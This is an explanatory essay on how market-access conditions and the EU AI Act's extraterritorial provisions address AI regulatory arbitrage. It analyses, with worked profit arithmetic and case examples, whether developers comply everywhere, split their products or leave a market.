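# Market-access conditions and border measures against AI regulatory arbitrage

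## Why rules in one country can be avoided from another

A market-access condition is a requirement a product must meet before anyone may sell or use it in a market, wherever its maker is based. Governments have long set such conditions for cars, medicines and food. The case for applying them to artificial intelligence (AI) starts from a weakness of national safety rules, which bind people in one country even though the models they concern can come from any other.

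A country may require developers to run costly safety tests on every advanced model before release, including tests of whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon. A developer there may then move to a country with no such law and keep selling from abroad. If it stays and pays for the tests, a foreign rival that skipped them can release sooner, charge less and take its customers. Some customers may not need a seller, because they can download a foreign model and run it on their own computers.

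Regulatory arbitrage means arranging where an AI system is built, based or sold to avoid a stricter country's rules. Legal scholars sometimes extend the term to manoeuvres that involve no relocation. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a study of ways around the European Union's AI Act, also discusses work on the law's computing-power thresholds, which a developer may be able to get around without moving anything. Market-access conditions address arbitrage that depends on location.

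Leakage, a word borrowed from climate policy, is the rise in unsafe activity elsewhere that a country's own rules cause. The leakage rate is that rise divided by the fall at home. Say developers in the strict country release ten untested models a year, and developers elsewhere release thirty. A testing law brings the home figure down to two, a fall of eight. Abroad the figure climbs to 32, because one developer emigrated and one foreign rival grew on the customers it won. The leakage rate is 2 ÷ 8, or 25%. With eight extra releases abroad it would be 100%, and the law would achieve nothing worldwide; beyond that, the law would do harm. Even at 25% the result is sobering. The country has cut its own untested releases by 80%, but the world's only from 40 to 34, or 15%. (Counting releases treats every model as equally dangerous, which formal models of worldwide harm need not do.)

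### Relocation, lost customers and harm from abroad

Politicians mention relocation more than any other channel. How much it matters depends on what the company moves. A company can move its legal seat but not its engineers, or train its models abroad but keep its head office at home, and a given rule may apply to one arrangement but not the other. A company that leaves can also keep its old customers. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026) describes firms that could be based in permissive countries and serve customers in strict ones through intermediaries.

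Developers in a strict country can lose market share to foreign rivals even if no company relocates. When a home developer complies with the law, its costs rise or its release is delayed by some months, and buyers switch to a competitor the law doesn't cover. The remedy depends on whether those buyers are at home or in third countries. A condition on sales in the strict country's market can stop the foreign rival from undercutting the home developer there, but it doesn't protect the home developer anywhere else.

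Some harms from AI also cross borders, no matter who causes them. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) point out in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that someone could release a biological agent far from where an AI system helped design it, and that AI-written propaganda or fraudulent email can target people in any country. Thieves might also copy a model. Much of this is not strictly leakage, because the thirty untested models abroad in the example were there before the law. A country could have a leakage rate of zero and still face nearly all the danger it faced before. It would then want to change what foreign developers do, which is harder than protecting its own firms from unfair competition.

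### Firms compete, and so do their governments

Countries, as well as companies, are competing for a lead in AI, which their governments see as a source of wealth and military power. Each government therefore fears that strict rules will put its own firms, and so the country, at a disadvantage. If only companies were competing, a regulator with a large market could solve much of the arbitrage problem by holding every seller to the same standard.

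Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the resulting attitude the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should give up safety oversight for speed, win first and fix problems later. Announcing a Senate hearing in 2025, Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to innovate faster, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". President Trump had by then rescinded the previous administration's order on AI safeguards. Abiri finds a narrower version of this attitude in China, where regulators dropped a blanket licensing requirement from their draft rules on generative AI before issuing them in July 2023, but kept security assessments and strict controls on content. Revell (2026), in *Top AI companies call for safety measures while critics warn regulation could*, reported that critics of new safety rules still invoked competition and China in September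 2026. In the same week, Kahn (2026), in *Push for AI regulation mounts as talk of AI's "existential" risks go*, described Trump resisting calls for a slowdown.

A company that would never relocate can still gain by suggesting it might, because the government worries about losing the national lead. The EU may be a recent example, since it delayed its rules even though the companies had not left. On 7 May 2026, its institutions agreed to postpone the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, according to Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted that some of the delay had been attributed to pressure from technology companies and the Trump administration. *European regulators move to relax some AI Act rules* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commissioner responsible, denied bowing to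 American pressure over the changes. Unfinished technical standards gave the EU another reason to wait.

### What a rule can attach to

A product rule governs how a system behaves when someone sells or uses it. If France forbade chatbots to give its residents instructions for making explosives, a developer could comply by adding a filter for French users and changing nothing elsewhere. A process rule, such as a duty to protect a model's weights from theft, governs how the developer trained, tested or secured the system. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run it, so a developer cannot guard them for France alone. A process rule therefore affects every market where that model is used. It is also harder to check, because an official in Paris who examines the finished product cannot see how a company in another country tested it.

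Enforcement also depends on how the model reaches its users. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and people use it through a website, an app or a programming interface (API), so a regulator can fine the provider or block the connection. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's help, so an order against the developer doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded.

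Governments have four instruments to choose from, and can combine them:

- A condition on the product admits a model only if that model meets the standard, for example by passing a set of safety tests.
- A condition on the developer admits a company's models only if the company follows certain practices wherever it works, such as securing its weights.
- A condition on the home country admits AI only from places that regulate it adequately, which is what Trager and colleagues propose under the name of jurisdictional certification.
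- A charge at the border, or border adjustment, leaves the market open but makes imports bear a cost equal to the one that domestic rules put on domestic producers.

All four assume that developers avoid a country's rules often enough to justify the trouble. That assumption deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets, because a developer deciding whether to comply or leave has more to consider than the cost of the tests.

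### Do AI developers really move?

Warnings about regulatory arbitrage are common, and Abiri collects many of them. The best known comes from OpenAI, which by Abiri's account warned that regulatory arbitrage would drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. The letter that OpenAI (2025) sent to the White House's science and technology office in March 2025 makes a different complaint. It lists the "regulatory arbitrage being created by individual American states" among China's advantages, because state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones. That is a worry about lost market share, not about AI development moving elsewhere.

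Other warnings in Abiri's collection do mention moving, but safety tests are seldom the reason. Anthropic, another leading American developer, told the US government that developers might have to relocate overseas if the country did not meet their energy needs. OpenAI told the British government that companies decide where to train models partly by regulatory clarity and ease of compliance, but it was discussing copyright. In a survey by Tech Nation, a British network for startups, 43% of UK founders said they were actively considering moving their headquarters abroad, but the accompanying evidence focused on shortages of talent and capital. The closest match to the opening case is Tshilidzi Marwala's essay *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (United Nations University, 2026), which imagines one country requiring strict stress-testing of advanced models while another has lax rules. Marwala writes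 that developers might move but gives no examples of any that did.

Abiri replies that the threat is overstated. Citing the legal scholar Anu Bradford, Abiri attributes Europe's lag in technology mainly to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets, with digital regulation a lesser cause. China, the supposed haven, also regulates AI, and a mandatory security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot ERNIE by about six months. Good rules can also save time. Britain's financial regulator cut the average wait for authorisation by 40% for firms that tested products under its supervision, and the median review of a new drug in the United States fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. Abiri concedes that bad rules do burden companies, citing the American banking reforms after the 2008 crisis, which added more than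 $50 billion a year to banks' costs and hit small banks hardest.

This is only half convincing as an answer to arbitrage. Most of it concerns whether rules slow an industry down, and it comes from finance and medicine, so it bears little on where an AI company chooses to locate. The drug figures compare a well-run regulator with a badly run one, but a company that moves to escape rules is choosing between a regulator and none. Another part of the article adds to the worry about lost customers. On a public ranking of chatbots, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Abiri takes this to mean that a lead gained through deregulation will not last, which seems right, but having close substitutes also makes it easy for customers to drop the tested model for the untested one.

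There is little evidence that AI developers moved because of safety rules in 2025 and 2026. The closest case is Bird, a Dutch communications-software company. Its chief executive, Robert Vis, said it was leaving because Europe lacked the environment to innovate in an era of AI. According to heise online's *Bird leaves EU*, Vis gave little more detail, and the company planned to keep paying tax in the Netherlands. The head of Siemens, Roland Busch, reportedly blamed EU law for the company's decision to direct most of a €1 billion industrial AI investment programme to the United States. That report, FoxxeLabs' *Siemens' $1B US Pivot Exposes EU AI Act's Industrial Competitiveness Crisis*, comes from a little-known site and describes Siemens moving investment, not relocating.

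OpenAI's leaders discussed leaving California in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*, though a spokesperson said there were no concrete plans to move. Their dispute with the state was over the company's conversion to a for-profit structure, and it ended in October with a signed agreement, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Meta withheld products from a market rather than relocating when it stopped releasing some models in Europe, after regulators objected to its use of Europeans' data for training.

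The broadest evidence on relocation covers young technology firms in general. The European Investment Bank's *Drivers of relocation by innovative EU startups and scaleups* (2026) draws on 71 interviews with founders and executives of companies that had moved all or part of their business out of the EU. The main reason for moving was access to markets and funding. More flexible regulation was one of several other reasons that came up often, but interviewees complained about bureaucracy and fragmented rules in general, and every firm interviewed had kept research and development in the EU. The study has no comparison group of firms that stayed. It also cites an estimate that nearly 30% of Europe's most valuable startups moved their headquarters abroad between 2008 and 2021, before the AI Act existed.

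Moving is physically difficult for the largest AI developers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe*, reported that Washington cut off foreign access to Anthropic's top models in June 2026 and that Austria urged the EU to explore giving the company a home. Austria was responding to the access ban, and the move would have taken Anthropic to the bloc with the stricter AI law. Within days the United States was restoring access, and Knudsen (2026), in *USA åpner opp for Anthropic igjen*, doubted that a move had ever been realistic. The Recursive's opinion piece *You can't regulate your way to AI sovereignty* explains that a company can move its offices and staff but would still depend on chips, cloud computing and electricity that are mostly in the United States or in American hands. By contrast, *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026) describes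 the sale of new crypto tokens as mobile by design, with potentially low relocation costs when American regulators tightened enforcement in 2017. A small firm adapting someone else's open-weight model may be closer to a token seller than to Anthropic in how easily it could move.

Some large developers have meanwhile been asking for rules. *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published a plan for regulation in July 2026 that included independent testing. *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic told the governor of California, its home state, that the state should be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk. Companies planning to relocate to avoid rules would be unlikely to ask for them.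 A fear of losing market share could explain the requests, though, because a company that expects to pay for testing has good reason to want its rivals to pay for it too.

Access to a big market can even pull firms towards strict rules. Norway is outside the EU, but both of its large technology associations supported the EU's AI law, and one wanted Norwegian law to match it closely so that its members could sell into the EU without obstruction. Computer Weekly heard talk of an exodus of business owners from Norway, but they were hurrying to escape an exit tax rather than AI rules.

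This evidence does not rule out the possibility that strict safety rules would drive developers out. The European Investment Bank found no reliable tool for tracking relocations across countries, so some moves may have gone unnoticed. The strictest rules have also had little time to take effect. In *Reading Between the Lines*, King & Spalding, a law firm critical of the AI Act, complains that the Act's practical effects "remain empirically unknown". The EU postponed the Act's high-risk duties before they applied, which also delayed the best available test of whether anyone would leave because of them.

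## How a developer chooses between complying, splitting its product and leaving

A developer that dislikes a country's rules can escape them by no longer selling there, without moving its offices. If it wants to keep selling there, it can build a version of its product that meets the rules. It can then offer that version to everyone, or sell it only in the regulated market and sell a different version elsewhere.

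The choice also affects people outside the regulated country. If developers comply everywhere, one government's safety rules protect people in other countries too. If they split their products, the rules protect only that government's residents. If they leave, those residents lose the product and people abroad are no safer.

### The choice as arithmetic

Let R be the developer's yearly profit in the regulated market and U its profit everywhere else. A compliant version costs F a year. If the developer also sells that version elsewhere, it loses d, because some customers there would have preferred a faster, cheaper or less restricted one. Keeping a second version costs k.

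- Complying everywhere yields R + U − F − d.
- Splitting the product yields R + U − F − k.
- Leaving the regulated market yields U.

A developer that stays in the regulated market earns revenue R there and pays the compliance cost F, whether it complies everywhere or splits its product. Complying everywhere adds a cost d and splitting adds a cost k, so complying everywhere is better whenever d is smaller than k. R and F affect only whether the developer stays. It leaves when R is less than F plus the smaller of d and k.

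Suppose R is 1.0, U is 3.0, F is 0.3, d is 0.2 and k is 0.5, all in billions of dollars. The table gives the developer's total profit with these figures, and then with one of them changed.

| | Comply everywhere | Split | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | **3.5** | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Second version is cheap (k = 0.05) | 3.5 | **3.65** | 3.0 |
| Compliance is expensive (F = 0.9) | 2.9 | 2.6 | **3.0** |

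U affects the choice even though it appears in all three totals, because d usually grows with it. If the compliant version loses the same share of foreign profit and U is 9.0, d rises to 0.6. Splitting then yields 9.2, and complying yields 9.1. Developers therefore tend to apply a rule only locally when it covers a small part of their business. But d can be negative if foreign customers take compliance as a sign of quality, and then there is no reason to split.

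A developer could also keep selling and ignore the rules, an option the arithmetic omits. It would earn R + U minus its expected penalties. With a 20% chance of a penalty of 1.5, the expected penalty is 0.3 and the total is 3.7, which is more than any option in the first row. A market-access condition therefore influences developers only if they expect someone to enforce it.

### When companies carry EU rules abroad

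Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules to other countries. The effect is de facto when companies voluntarily apply the rules worldwide, and de jure when other governments copy them into law. Bradford's 2020 book *The Brussels Effect* gives five conditions for the de facto kind, and each factors into a developer's calculation of whether to comply, split its product or leave.

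The market must be large enough that R outweighs the cost of staying. The regulator needs the capacity to write workable rules, which keeps F down, and to punish firms that break them. The rules must be stricter than those elsewhere, or companies would have no stricter standard to apply abroad. The rules must also target something inelastic, meaning that it does not shrink or move away in response. Consumers rarely emigrate to get a cheaper app, but a hedge fund can move its assets. Finally, production must be indivisible, meaning that making two versions costs more than it gains (k exceeds d).

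Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied a broader version of these conditions to the EU's draft AI Act. They put the EU's share of the world AI market at 15% or more, and cited estimates of 20% and 22%. The worked example assumes a higher share, with a quarter of all profit coming from the regulated market. At 15% of the same total profit, R would be 0.6 and U would be 3.4. Complying everywhere would still be the best option, but its lead over leaving would shrink from 0.5 to 0.1.

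A large market's rules spread abroad only if the companies in it also sell elsewhere. EU chemicals rules spread because the chemicals trade is global, while rules for the mostly regional metals industry did not. AI developers are largely multinational, which favours a Brussels effect, but many uses that the draft classed as high-risk are local. Governments tend to buy their border-control systems at home, for instance, and few companies check consumers' credit in more than one country. Rules also spread more easily when a market has only a few big sellers, because they can all adopt the same rules without losing customers to one another. Google and Facebook, for example, both applied the EU's code of conduct on hate speech worldwide.

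Siegmann and Anderljung also break down d and k. The loss from selling the compliant version abroad (d) includes lost sales and any compliance cost that rises with the number of customers, such as staff to oversee the system. The cost of a second version (k) includes duplicate engineering, separate paperwork and a way to tell which customers are in the EU. A company that sells different versions in different regions has already paid much of this second cost, so it is more likely to split its product again.

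The European Commission estimated that the draft rules would add 6–10% to the cost of developing a high-risk system, and a study for the Commission put the increase as high as 17%. That is modest for a company with large European sales, but much of the cost is fixed, which hurts small firms. Setting up a quality management system alone would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year. After paying that annual cost, a startup earning €100,000 a year in the EU would need nearly seven years to recover even the lower setup cost.

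Critics think the burden is heavier than such estimates suggest. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation*, argues that the Act imposes significant costs on American firms, the EU's leading suppliers, and could deter American investment in AI. Hersey (2025), in *US AI companies obey EU rules, lawmaker says*, reports that Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, told an audience in October 2025 that big American companies were complying because the European market was so large and their profit margins there so high. McNamara also doubted whether the EU could withstand American political pressure. He has an interest in saying that the law works, but his account is compatible with Nagrath's, because a company can resent paying a high F and still stay because R is higher.

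### Why process rules travel further than product rules

The cost of a second version depends on when in development it splits from the first, a point Siegmann and Anderljung call the fork. A developer designs a system, gathers data, trains a model, adjusts it for particular uses, tests it and releases it through an app or another interface. A late fork is cheap. Tesla, for example, used a software update to limit Autopilot in Europe to meet revised driver-assistance rules, and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. An early fork, such as using different training data, may require training and maintaining a second model.

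Developers can usually meet a product rule with a late fork, such as a filter or a notice that they add only in the regulated country. A process rule governs steps that come before the fork. If a regulator requires tests for dangerous capabilities, the developer tests the one model that it sells in every country. If the tests reveal a fault, it is awkward to repair that fault only for Europeans. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that an American court might conclude that the company had good reason to know about the problem at home. (They add, as speculation, that this could also lead some companies to keep their European risk teams separate.)

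Process rules make both worldwide compliance and withdrawal more likely, so they aren't always the better tool for a government that wants its standards to spread. Such a rule makes k very large, which leaves the developer to choose between complying everywhere and leaving. With the starting figures, it complies. But if the compliant model would lose 0.8 in other markets, complying everywhere yields 2.9 and leaving yields 3.0, so the developer leaves. Under a product rule that it could meet with a cheap second version, it would have stayed and made 3.65.

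Developers can follow some process rules only for the market that imposes them. Alex Engler's 2022 Brookings analysis, *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, gives the example of a company that builds hiring software. The company may train separate models for different jobs and regions, and it could follow the EU's rules on data and testing only for the European ones. LinkedIn would find that much harder because its algorithms learn from one worldwide network of users.

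A developer can also release a model in some markets before others. If a rule requires tests before a model goes on sale in Europe, the developer can still sell the untested model elsewhere while Europeans wait for the results. Only a rule that covers the developer's conduct everywhere would prevent this.

### The precedent of data protection

People who expect EU rules on AI to spread usually point to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which took effect in 2018. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2019 study which found that 58% of popular websites gave American users two GDPR rights, to have their data erased and to take it elsewhere. They also cite a survey by the accountants PwC in which 68% of American companies expected to spend between $1 million and $10 million on compliance, and 9% expected to spend more.

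58% of the sites offered Americans both rights, which is good evidence that many companies chose not to split, though the other 42% did not offer both. The spending figures show only that companies paid F. Extending these rights also probably cost little. Once a company has built a way to delete Europeans' data, it can let Americans use it at little cost and avoid having to work out who is European. A safety rule that makes an AI model slower or less useful would cost more to extend.

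The GDPR also applies to companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour. Greenleaf's *EU AI Act* therefore separates the legal reach of EU law from voluntary adoption by companies and copying by legislatures. The Brussels effect begins when an American company that must protect its European customers' data gives the same protection to customers in Ohio. Many figures offered as evidence of this effect, including some for the AI Act, do not separate legally required compliance from voluntary adoption.

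Governments copied the privacy law too. Six countries, including Japan, Argentina and New Zealand, had adopted similar rules by the time Siegmann and Anderljung wrote. Some scholars partly credit the spread of European privacy norms to an older treaty, the Council of Europe's Convention 108, which influenced the EU's first data protection law in 1995.

### What companies have done under the AI Act

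Siegmann and Anderljung thought the AI Act was most likely to have a de facto effect on medical devices and other products already under EU safety law, because manufacturers tend to sell one design worldwide and would have to repeat costly studies for a second. They thought an effect was plausible for software used to hire or manage workers, and likely for some general-purpose models, the large models on which developers build other systems. They did not expect companies to apply the Act's bans abroad.

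Most of this forecast remains untested because the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) notes that the amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for stand-alone systems such as hiring software would have applied. The duties for stand-alone systems now begin in December 2027, and those for AI in medical devices and other products already under EU safety law begin in August 2028. The duty to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot took effect in August 2026. Brookings had predicted that most websites would show such notices worldwide, though phone apps might show them only in Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung were less sure, because a company can easily limit a notice to European visitors. Since d and k are both close to zero, the calculation barely favours either outcome. Even if the notices spread,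 that would be little evidence about rules that cost more to follow.

There is more evidence on general-purpose models. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI have voluntarily aligned with elements of the EU's code of practice for these models, according to an analysis by the Thomson Reuters Foundation. Hajdari (2026), in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, reports that the prospect of continued access to the European market motivated them. This fits the forecast, but it is hard to tell how much these companies changed. Siegmann and Anderljung thought in 2022 that some general-purpose models might already meet many of the draft's requirements. A company that has to change little has a low F and little to gain from splitting its product.

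Other developers seem to have neither complied nor left. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, assessed 39 of these summaries and counted another 20 as missing. It could find only one from a Chinese developer, MiniMax, although DeepSeek, Alibaba and several other Chinese companies had recently released models.

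A developer may have reasons to withhold a summary even when it takes little work to write. Once the summary is public, anyone in the world can read it, including competitors and copyright holders looking for grounds to sue, so the developer cannot limit the disclosure to Europe.

Until recently such developers had little reason to fear enforcement. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reported in late August that the EU's AI Office had not yet acted against any company for misconduct, though it had just gained the power to request information and ask for access to models. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Both companies have large businesses to protect in Europe. The Commission will find it harder to put similar pressure on a developer with few European sales, and may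 not be able to.

### What a mention of the AI Act proves

The largest body of evidence on company behaviour comes from public disclosures. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) examined what 2,972 companies around the world had published about their use of AI. Only 13% said they aligned their AI strategy with a formal governance framework, and 53% of those named the AI Act. In a later analysis described by Hajdari, the Foundation found that 47% of the companies citing the Act were headquartered outside the EU, and called this evidence of a Brussels effect.

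The percentages translate into small numbers of companies. About 200, or 7% of the sample, cited the Act, and fewer than 100 of those were based outside the EU. American companies made up 35% of the non-EU group, or about 34 firms. The Foundation described the effect as "not yet broad-based" and concentrated where companies had the strongest market incentives to align. This is consistent with the arithmetic, since a company with a large R has the most reason to take notice of the Act. Technology firms accounted for nearly 40% of the non-EU group, and one in five American IT companies in the sample mentioned the Act.

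A mention shows that someone at the company considered the Act relevant enough to name in public, but not that the company changed a product, let alone the version it sells outside Europe. The Act also covers foreign firms whose systems people use in the EU. The Euronews article explains this, but only after opening with the claim that nearly half of the companies citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it. Some of the companies counted as evidence of a Brussels effect may therefore only be preparing to obey a law that applies to them.

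Companies' public disclosures are also a poor guide to what they do. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO found that companies mostly described their governance in general terms and rarely showed how it worked day to day. Only 12.4% reported a policy to ensure that a human oversees their AI systems.

By December 2025 the Commission's AI Pact, a scheme to help companies prepare for the Act, had 3,265 members, according to the European Commission's *AI Pact marks one year of progress on trustworthy AI in Europe* (2025). Just over 230 of them had voluntarily pledged to act before the legal deadlines. These figures have a similar weakness, because a company can prepare early for European law without changing anything it sells in other countries. Comparing the versions of the same product sold in several countries before and after a rule took effect would provide better evidence.

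### Companies that held products back

The best-known withdrawals from the EU involve Meta and Apple. In June 2024 Meta paused the European launch of its Meta AI assistant after the Irish data protection regulator asked it to delay training on Europeans' posts. In July Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. The September licence for its Llama 3.2 models denied people living in the EU and companies based there rights to the multimodal versions, though Europeans could still use products that other firms had built with them. Meta AI reached Europe in March 2025 with fewer features than in the United States. The licence for Llama 4, published the following month, kept the exclusion.

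Apple announced in June 2024 that it would hold back Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, from the EU. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires large platforms to work with rivals' products. The features reached European iPhones in spring 2025, about five months after they reached American iPhones.

Neither company was refusing to run safety tests, so these cases are weak evidence of how developers would respond to a testing requirement. They do show how small R can be. Apple kept selling iPhones in Europe, so it gave up only the extra profit from the AI features. Meta lost even less by excluding Europeans from its Llama models, which were free to download. A developer that would never abandon the European market may readily withhold a single product from it. A government estimating whether companies will stay should therefore look at the profit from the product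 its rule affects, which may be a small part of what a company earns in that market.

The two companies' later decisions also show that withdrawal can be temporary. Delay is often cheaper than leaving for good, because the developer loses only a few months of R and learns how regulators will interpret a rule. Siegmann and Anderljung similarly expected that developers might launch elsewhere first and pay for compliance later. Splitting is also common. An opinion piece in The Brussels Times, *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, says that some American firms responded to earlier EU laws on online platforms by redesigning only their European services.

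### Few governments have copied the Act

The sceptics have a stronger case on the de jure side. Anda Bologa of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) found that Peru had passed AI laws modelled on the EU's and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks, both stalled in the legislature. Britain, Japan, Singapore, Australia, New Zealand and Switzerland had chosen lighter approaches. South Korea's law used the EU's language of risk and transparency but left out its heavy pre-launch inspections and capped fines at about €21,000, compared with up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover in the EU. Norway was bringing the Act into its own law, but it has far closer legal ties to the EU than the others.

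Bologa collects several explanations. The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo blames the complexity of the Act, which combines product safety checks, tests of fundamental rights and voluntary codes. Marco Almada and Anca Radu of the University of Luxembourg argue that the EU moved ahead of international efforts, including those of the G7 and the Council of Europe. The GDPR is a weaker precedent because governments broadly agreed that privacy needed protection, whereas many see more benefit than risk in AI and so have little reason to copy the EU's rules. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, thinks the Act's influence abroad looks more like cooperation among several approaches, each open to revision, than like the spread of one standard.

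The Brussels Times piece replies that running separate systems of AI governance for different markets may be too complex and legally risky, so companies will find it safer to treat the Act as their worldwide benchmark. In effect, it claims that k is larger than d. That is plausible for rules on how a company manages risk, but much less so for a rule the company can satisfy by adding a filter. The piece cites the Foundation's disclosure figures as evidence, but they cannot settle the question. Bologa's article for CEPA allows that the Act could still gain influence if a serious AI accident led governments to look for a ready-made law, or if a few large developers decided to build one product to the EU's specifications and pass the requirements on to their suppliers.

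Few governments have copied the EU's rules, which makes the de facto effect more fragile but does not refute it, because a developer can comply everywhere even if no other government adopts them. In the last row of the table, where compliance costs 0.9, the developer leaves a regulated market worth 1.0. If a second market of the same size adopted identical rules, R would rise to 2.0 and U would fall to 2.0. Complying everywhere would still yield 2.9, but leaving would yield only 2.0, so the developer would stay.

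## Which laws reach foreign developers, and what triggers them

A developer only has to choose between complying, splitting its product and leaving if the regulated country's law applies to it. An extraterritorial requirement is a legal duty that binds people or firms outside the country that made the law. Legislators who write one must decide what connection with their country is enough for the duty to apply.

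How easily a developer can escape a law depends on what triggers it. If the law covers only companies with an office in the country, a developer can close its office and keep selling there. If it covers anyone who sells there, the developer has to stop selling to escape it. Greenleaf counts two extraterritorial provisions in the EU's AI Act. One covers foreign companies that supply AI in the EU, and the other covers some that supply nothing there, if people in the EU use their systems' output.

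### Supplying AI in the EU

The Act has separate rules for models and for systems. According to European Commission guidance, a model becomes a system when someone adds the components people need to use it, such as a chat window. Both sets of rules apply to a foreign "provider" (roughly, the company that develops the AI and offers it under its own name) once that company places the model or system on the EU market.

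*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the current text, defines "placing on the market" as making something available in the EU for the first time. "Making available" means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of business, with or without payment, so a free chatbot counts. API access also counts, because one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) lists it among the ways to place a model on the market.

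The EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before release. A company in Toronto could train a model able to help design a pathogen, use it for years in its own laboratory and never come under the Act. Europeans would still be in danger if someone stole the weights.

Developers can also avoid the EU's duties for model providers by contract. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines for general-purpose models, a developer may clearly exclude the EU from the places where customers can use its model. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider. The duties then fall on a firm that did not train the model and may know little about how the developer tested it.

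### A hosted model for a German bank

Northlight is an imaginary developer in Toronto with a yearly turnover of €300 million and no office in Europe. Its first European customer is a bank in Frankfurt, whose employees will use Northlight's hosted chatbot to draft letters and search internal documents. Northlight's European sales will be about €6 million a year.

Before Northlight places its general-purpose model and its system on the EU market, it must appoint an authorised representative in the EU by written mandate, under Article 54 of the AI Act (reproduced by RGPD as *Article 54*). The representative keeps a copy of the model's technical documentation for ten years and responds to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. According to a summary on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a representative whose client breaks the rules must end the arrangement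 and inform the AI Office. Friedl (2025) finds the same mechanism in earlier EU laws, including the GDPR, the Digital Services Act and the rules on medical devices.

Northlight must also write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on its model, adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. If training the model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". Northlight must then notify the Commission, test the model for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

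Most of these are process rules. The EU could not simply order a Canadian company to guard its computers in Toronto, but it can make that a condition of selling to a bank in Frankfurt. The sale in Frankfurt triggers the rules, but the company must do much of what they require outside the EU.

Suppose the bank's employees later start using the chatbot to assess loan applicants' creditworthiness, which the Act classes as a high-risk use. By changing the chatbot's purpose, the bank becomes the provider of the high-risk system and takes on the duties that go with it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, requires the original provider to help with documentation and technical access in such cases, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in Northlight's terms of service could therefore leave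 the bank with nearly all of the work.

Northlight could not escape this way if it marketed a credit-scoring product itself, because it would be the provider. *Article 22*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires foreign providers of high-risk systems to appoint a representative too. If Northlight failed to appoint one and did not correct this in time, national authorities could restrict the product, prohibit it or take it off the market, according to a summary accompanying the Commission's *Article 83*.

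### When only the output reaches Europe

Suppose that Northlight sold nothing to the bank or anyone else in the EU. Its customer is a recruitment agency in Manila. A Dutch retailer hires the agency to rank job applicants, and the agency runs the applications through Northlight's system and sends the ranking to Amsterdam.

The EU AI Act covers providers and deployers in other countries "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. Recital 22 of the Act gives the example of a European company that contracts out work to a foreign one, which performs it with an AI system the Act would class as high-risk. Without this provision, European companies could avoid the rules by sending regulated work abroad and importing the results. Preventing circumvention is one of the purposes stated in the recital.

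The output rule, however, covers systems but does not mention models, so Northlight would owe none of the general-purpose model duties, including those on dangerous capabilities and theft. It would also seem not to need a representative in the EU, because that duty begins when a developer puts a model or a high-risk system on the EU market. Without one, European authorities would have jurisdiction over the Toronto company but no contact for it in Europe.

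Northlight may not know that the Dutch retailer exists. Under the article, it is enough that someone uses the output in the EU, while the recital refers to output "intended to be used" there. Read literally, the article would subject a developer to European law because of a decision by its customer's customer. The recital's version is fairer, but it would let a developer avoid the Act by not asking where its customers' work ends up.

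The Brussels Times piece argues that the output rule makes it hard for companies that operate worldwide to ignore Europe. That is probably true of a multinational with European subsidiaries, but a company like Northlight could ignore Europe quite easily until an authority discovered how the retailer was choosing its staff.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

The output rule also triggers few duties for now, because the EU has postponed the main ones for hiring and credit-scoring systems. The table gives the current timetable.

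| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models released from this date | 2 August 2025 |
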